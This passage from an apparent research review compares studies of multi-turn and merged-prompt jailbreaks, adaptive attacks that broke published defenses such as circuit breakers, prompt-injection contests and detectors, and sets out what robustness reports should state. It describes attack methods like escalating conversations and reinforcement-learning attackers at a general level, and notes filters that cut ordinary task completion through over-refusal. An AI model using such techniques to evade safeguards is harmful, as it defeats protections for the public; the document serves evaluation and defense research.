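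This suggests that turns help an attacker find a jailbreak but are not needed to deliver it. During the search, the red-teamer uses each reply to decide what to try next. Once the messages exist, someone else can send them all at once. That seems plausible, but the 17.5 points probably overstate the advantage of merging, because the comparison puts the conversations at a disadvantage. The red-teamers wrote each message in response to one of Scale's defended models. A different model replies differently, so the later messages may no longer fit.

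Ha and colleagues also scored only the last reply in a replayed conversation, whereas the single reply to a merged prompt can answer every message. Harmful material from an early turn can therefore count toward the merged prompt's score but not the conversation's. One of their measures compares the best of three merged versions with a single replay, which gives the merged prompts the kind of retry advantage described above.

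None of the four models had any of the defenses from the Scale study. The experiment therefore didn't test whether a merged prompt could get past RR or CYGNET when the whole attack is visible from the start.

### Holding budgets and judges fixed

Effort and scoring can also distort comparisons between multi-turn attacks. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, ran five automated ones on the same 159 HarmBench requests. They first used the settings from each attack's own paper, with up to 50 interactions with the target model, and then allowed at most ten interactions and no restarts. Separately, they replaced each attack's own judge with a rule that three judges must all agree. These are the ASRs on Llama-3-8B without any added defense:

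| Attack | Original budget, own judge | Smaller budget, own judge | Original budget, three judges | Smaller budget, three judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FITD | 93.1% | 88.7% | 25.2% | 22.6% |
| Chain of Attack | 83.7% | 62.9% | 41.5% | 34.6% |
| X-Teaming | 76.6% | 45.3% | 59.5% | 39.0% |
| Crescendo | 61.0% | 57.9% | 52.8% | 45.9% |
| ActorBreaker | 52.2% | 25.2% | 29.6% | 18.9% |

X-Teaming, in which several language models plan and revise the attack, fell from 76.6% to 45.3% under the smaller budget. FITD (foot in the door), which escalates through small steps, hardly depended on the budget but fell from 93.1% to 25.2% when three judges had to agree. With both controls in place, Crescendo moved from fourth place to first. A unanimity rule can only lower an attack success rate, so 25.2% is not necessarily more accurate than 93.1%. But the drops were so uneven that the original ranking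 is weak evidence of which attack is best.

The choice of judge made a similar difference when Song and colleagues replayed MHJ on a DeepSeek model with seven billion parameters. The ASR was 29.3% with Llama Guard as the judge and 4.8% with GPT-4o-mini. Song and colleagues also compared automated judges with human graders on a sample of their own conversations. For the DeepSeek model, the graders agreed with Llama Guard 77% of the time and with a GPT judge only 13% of the time. For GPT-4.1-mini, they agreed with the GPT judge 91% of the time and with Llama Guard 79% of the time. A judge's reliability may therefore depend on which model it is judging.

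Li and colleagues used the same two kinds of judge for people and algorithms, so large differences from scoring are less likely in their study. But they did not give people and algorithms equal budgets, and the X-Teaming result shows that changing the budget alone can change an ASR by more than 30 points.

Zhang and colleagues also replaced Crescendo's components one at a time with their counterparts from other attacks. Replacing the component that writes the prompts made the most difference, while those that repair failed prompts or control when to retry mattered less. Crescendo and X-Teaming, the two strongest attacks under both controls, write each prompt based on the target's last reply, while the other three plan their prompts in advance.

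This may partly answer the reviewer's question about the human advantage, although the prompt writers differ in other ways too. Reading replies is not enough by itself, since PAIR also reads them and still succeeded on fewer than 6% of the requests against RR and against LAT.

### Evidence that turns matter

*MultiBreak* provides the main evidence that the turns themselves matter. The benchmark contains 10,389 conversations of two to six turns, most written by language models that Song and colleagues trained for the purpose. They used another model, ADV-LLM, to write single-turn attacks for the same harmful goals. The conversations succeeded more often, and their advantage grew with the number of turns. In the categories where single prompts did worst, six-turn conversations raised the attack success rate by up to 44.8%. The user's messages are fixed in advance, so adaptation to the target's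 replies cannot explain the difference.

Selection might explain some of the gap. Song and colleagues kept conversations that had already jailbroken several models, and the single-turn prompts came from a different generator. The 44.8% also comes from the five categories with the lowest single-turn attack success rates. Some of those rates were probably low by chance and would have been higher in a second test.

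*MultiBreak* and M2S appear to conflict because they tested different things. In M2S, Ha and colleagues combined the attacker's messages into one, and the attacks were no less effective. In *MultiBreak*, Song and colleagues changed the messages as well as the number of turns, and the longer attacks did better. Both results would make sense if a longer conversation lets an attacker build up context, and that context works just as well in one long message.

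## How defenses have been tested since the study

The six automated attacks in the Scale study ran on default settings, so it was unclear how well such attacks would do if tuned to each defense. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tuned stronger algorithms to each of 12 published defenses. These adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12, although most of the defenses' developers had reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, published the work at USENIX Security, a major computer-security conference, in 2026.

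### Stronger algorithms

One of the 12 defenses was circuit breakers, the method behind RR. In Scale's study, six automated attacks together broke RR on 8.3% of requests, and human red-teamers broke it on 51.7%. Nasr and colleagues broke the defense on 100% of HarmBench requests with an automated attack that uses reinforcement learning. A language model without safety training writes a prompt, receives the target's answer and a score, and then writes another, for five rounds per session. The attack runs 32 sessions per request, for a total of 160 prompts, and training adjusts the model's weights to favor prompts that score well.

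RR's low attack success rate (ASR) under automated attack in 2024 was therefore probably due in large part to weak attack algorithms. Unlike Scale's red-teamers, the new attacker had a score that depended partly on the probability the model gave to a harmful answer, which a chat user can't see. But it apparently sent each prompt in a new conversation. If so, an automated attack can break circuit breakers without a multi-turn conversation, given enough attempts and detailed feedback.

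Nasr and colleagues allowed their attackers plenty of computation because they wanted to know whether an attacker could break a defense at all. Their success rates therefore don't show how much work an ordinary attacker would need.

### Pooling hundreds of attackers

Nasr and colleagues also held a prompt injection contest with $20,000 in prizes and more than 500 participants. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material, such as an email or a web page, that an AI agent reads while working for someone else. The aim is to make the agent do something its user never asked for. Contestants wrote the hidden text, watched the agent's reasoning and actions, and revised the text. They did not converse with the model or ask it for forbidden information, so the contest supports the 2024 study's lesson about human attackers but does not replicate the experiment.

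In 29 scenarios, Nasr and colleagues could compare the contestants with an automated search. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69% of them (20 of 29) with up to 800 queries each. The 100% is a pooled figure, and pooling hundreds of people can turn very low individual success rates into a near-perfect score. Suppose that 300 people attempt a scenario and each has an independent 1% chance of success. The chance that at least one of them succeeds is

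1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

although 99% of them would be expected to fail.

The gap between individual contestants and the search was much smaller. Of the three people who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. The search had only one run per scenario, and Nasr and colleagues think several runs would have helped it significantly. But contestants put more effort into some scenarios than others, so their individual scores may understate what they could do.

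The pooled figure is more relevant for a public product, because one person can find an attack and share it with everyone else. The individual figure is a better guide to what one determined person could do alone.

The success rate per submission is less useful than either. It ranged from 0.0% to 43.7% and was sometimes higher with a defense than without one. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, 23.8% of submissions succeeded against a filter called PromptGuard, compared with 9.3% against the undefended model. This is probably because some people submitted more attempts than others and the prizes for short prompts encouraged them to resubmit attacks that already worked, not because the filter made the model easier to attack.

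A larger contest had a similarly low success rate per submission. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin et al., 2025) describes a month-long public competition against agents built on 22 leading models. Participants submitted 1.8 million prompt injections, of which more than 60,000 (about 3.3%) succeeded. The agents were less safe than this rate suggests, because an attacker can keep trying and reuse whatever works. The organizers made a benchmark from the contest's attacks, and it achieved success rates near 100% on every agent they tested. They also found little correlation between an agent's robustness and its model's capability or size.

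### Defenses and detectors for conversations

Other researchers have since built defenses specifically for multi-turn attacks. Song and colleagues tested two of them on MultiBreak, their collection of multi-turn jailbreaks. X-Boundary, which adds a separately trained component to the model, cut the attack success rate on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model from 62.1% to 18.1%. NBF-LLM, which is designed to steer the dialogue, cut the rate to 24.0% on the same model and from 71.0% to 19.4% on GPT-4.1-mini. Both defenses worked best against requests about weapons, fraud and hacking, and less well against requests for risky medical or financial advice.

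These are large reductions, but the attacks were fixed scripts that nobody had adapted to either defense. RR and LAT also looked strong in 2024 until people started adjusting to them. A fair test of X-Boundary or NBF-LLM would need attackers who know about the defense and can respond to it.

A detector, which flags suspicious conversations instead of changing the model, faces a further problem: it has to let ordinary conversations through. Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, tested one on all 537 conversations in MHJ, the dataset from the Scale study. Their detector extends GradSafe, which pairs a user's text with a compliant opening ("Sure") and computes the gradient, which indicates how the model's weights would have to change to make that opening more likely. Harmful requests tend to produce similar gradients, so the score for a text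 x is

score(x) = cos(gradient for x, average gradient for known harmful requests)

Sheta and colleagues scored short runs of user messages, called windows, and gave each conversation its highest window score. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless conversation (0.5 is guessing). With windows of three messages, the AUC was 0.98 when the harmless conversations were synthetic chats about topics such as cooking and travel. It fell to 0.76 when they were replaced with 2,000 real conversations from WildChat, a collection of chatbot logs. A threshold that wrongly flagged 8.7% of the synthetic chats flagged 90.9% of the real ones. Some of the WildChat conversations contained jailbreak attempts, but these are unlikely to explain most of the flags.

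The detector worked best when it scored one message at a time, with an AUC of 0.81, and it caught about half of the MHJ attacks at a false-alarm rate of 10%. Longer windows made detection worse, probably because harmless messages dilute the signal from the harmful one. On a Qwen model, however, the detector was barely better than guessing at any window length.

The detector failed completely on 149 successful attacks by Crescendo, the automated method that escalates from harmless questions. With one-message windows, its AUC was 0.50, no better than chance. With three-message windows, it was 0.31, meaning the attacks looked more innocent than ordinary chats. The harmful material in a Crescendo attack tends to appear in the model's replies, which this detector doesn't read. In the Scale study, defenses that mostly withstood automated attacks failed against people, whereas this detector caught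 many human attacks but missed an automated one, so testing against one kind of attack can't replace testing against the other.

### Frontier models in 2026

The 2024 success rates do not apply to today's leading commercial models, which were trained differently and have additional safeguards. Replaying the old attacks on newer models doesn't establish much either, because the measured success rate can depend heavily on which model judges the responses. When Song and colleagues ran MHJ conversations on OpenAI's GPT-5, the attack success rate was 8.7% with Llama Guard as the judge and 42.2% with GPT-4o-mini.

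Better evidence comes from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body whose experts attack models before and after release. They look for universal jailbreaks, which Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, describes as working consistently enough to help someone through a harmful process with many steps, not just producing a one-off harmful answer. Davies, who leads the institute's red team, said that the time needed to find one had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours for some models over six months, though his team eventually broke every system it tested. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* likewise describes a 40-fold difference, but only for certain kinds of request. According to Davies, finding a jailbreak took about 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content.

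Such times also depend on the testers' access. OpenAI gave the institute's team unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, model versions with some guardrails removed, and the reasoning of its safety monitors. It also switched off some protections so that the team could test others separately. An equally skilled outsider without this access would probably need longer.

In 2026 experts at the UK's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including in multi-turn tasks, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that breaking the newest ChatGPT's hacking safeguards took about six hours, probably in the same test. Expert testing of this kind is now partly automated. The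 Star article describes the team using an algorithm to send thousands of prompts to another system after it had refused, and in February 2026 the institute announced an automated attack that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

Defenses differ greatly between developers. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, published by the research organization FAR.AI in July 2026, compares four leading models by the cost of a universal jailbreak for chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack in the test, and FAR.AI estimated that a universal jailbreak for either would cost at least $14,000. It estimated that breaking Gemini 3.1 Pro or Grok 4.5 would cost less than $300. The $14,000 lower bound applies only to the attacks FAR.AI tried, and a better attack might cost less.

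OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-6 Astra, in September. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists the model's layers of protection as refusal training, classifiers that screen for misuse, and later detection of abuse, with stricter limits for accounts that seem risky. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also covers tests against multi-turn attackers that adjust to the model's answers. The model passes at a budget of n attempts only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. Astra did better than earlier models against attackers that OpenAI had kept out of its training. The tests left out the model's production classifiers, so they probably understate the protection of the full product.

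Astra's prompt-injection results, by contrast, come from a version with safeguards enabled. Gray Swan, the company behind CYGNET, estimated an attack success rate of 8.5% within 15 attempts, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Gray Swan used 1,810 attacks from contests held months before Astra's release, so attackers working on Astra itself might do considerably better.

Cisco published a broader comparison in 2026. The company sells a product called AI Defense, so it has a commercial interest in showing that models need outside protection. Across 15 closed models, the ASR ranged from 2.19% to 64.91% for single-turn attacks and from 7.89% to 88.30% for multi-turn attacks. The rate rose from 2.74% to 24.68% for GPT-5.4 and from 18.10% to 73.35% for Gemini 3 Pro, but fell from 34.05% to 7.89% for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite. The two tests used different prompts, so comparing them does not isolate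 the effect of additional turns. Cisco also ran an average of only about 97 conversations per model, compared with 2,006 single prompts. Still, the drop for Nova 2 Lite is hard to reconcile with any general rule that models are weaker over several turns.

### What a robustness report should state

Human testing takes a lot of time (Scale's unlearning test alone took 240 hours) and is hard to repeat. An adaptive algorithm is a sensible first test, because if it breaks a defense, human testers aren't needed to show that the defense is weak. A defense that passes still needs human testers, since people broke all nine of the scenarios that Nasr and colleagues' search failed to break. Nasr and colleagues suggest that developers start by spending some time attacking their own defense by hand, as LAT's developers did, and then make it easy for others to attack it.

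Whoever does the testing, readers need the following information to interpret the result:

- **Threat model.** The report should state what the attackers could see and change, which safeguards were on, and how the model was configured. In Cisco's tests, switching on reasoning cut the multi-turn ASR of Grok 4.1 Fast from 88.30% to 43.47%.
- **Budget.** This includes attempts, turns, hours and money. A curve of success against budget, like the one in OpenAI's system card, is more informative than a single rate.
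- **Judge.** Readers need to know who or what decided that an attack had succeeded, and how often a human check agreed. Automated attackers can learn to exploit a scoring rule, so Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand.
- **Individual and pooled success.** A report should give the results of typical attackers and of the best one, as well as the share of requests that anyone broke and the number of people who tried.
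- **Adaptation.** It matters whether the attackers knew how the defense worked. Against MELON, a defense that runs an agent twice and compares its actions, Nasr and colleagues' search succeeded 76% of the time without that knowledge and 95% with it.
- **Refusals of harmless requests.** Developers should measure these at the same settings as the attacks, since a model that refuses everything has an ASR of zero. PIGuard was the most resistant of the four filters that Nasr and colleagues tested, but with it Gemini 2.5 Pro completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks, down from 74%. For Astra, OpenAI reports fewer refusals of harmless requests than for earlier models, but the company also warns that the surrounding safeguards will sometimes interrupt legitimate work. A report on a whole product should count both.
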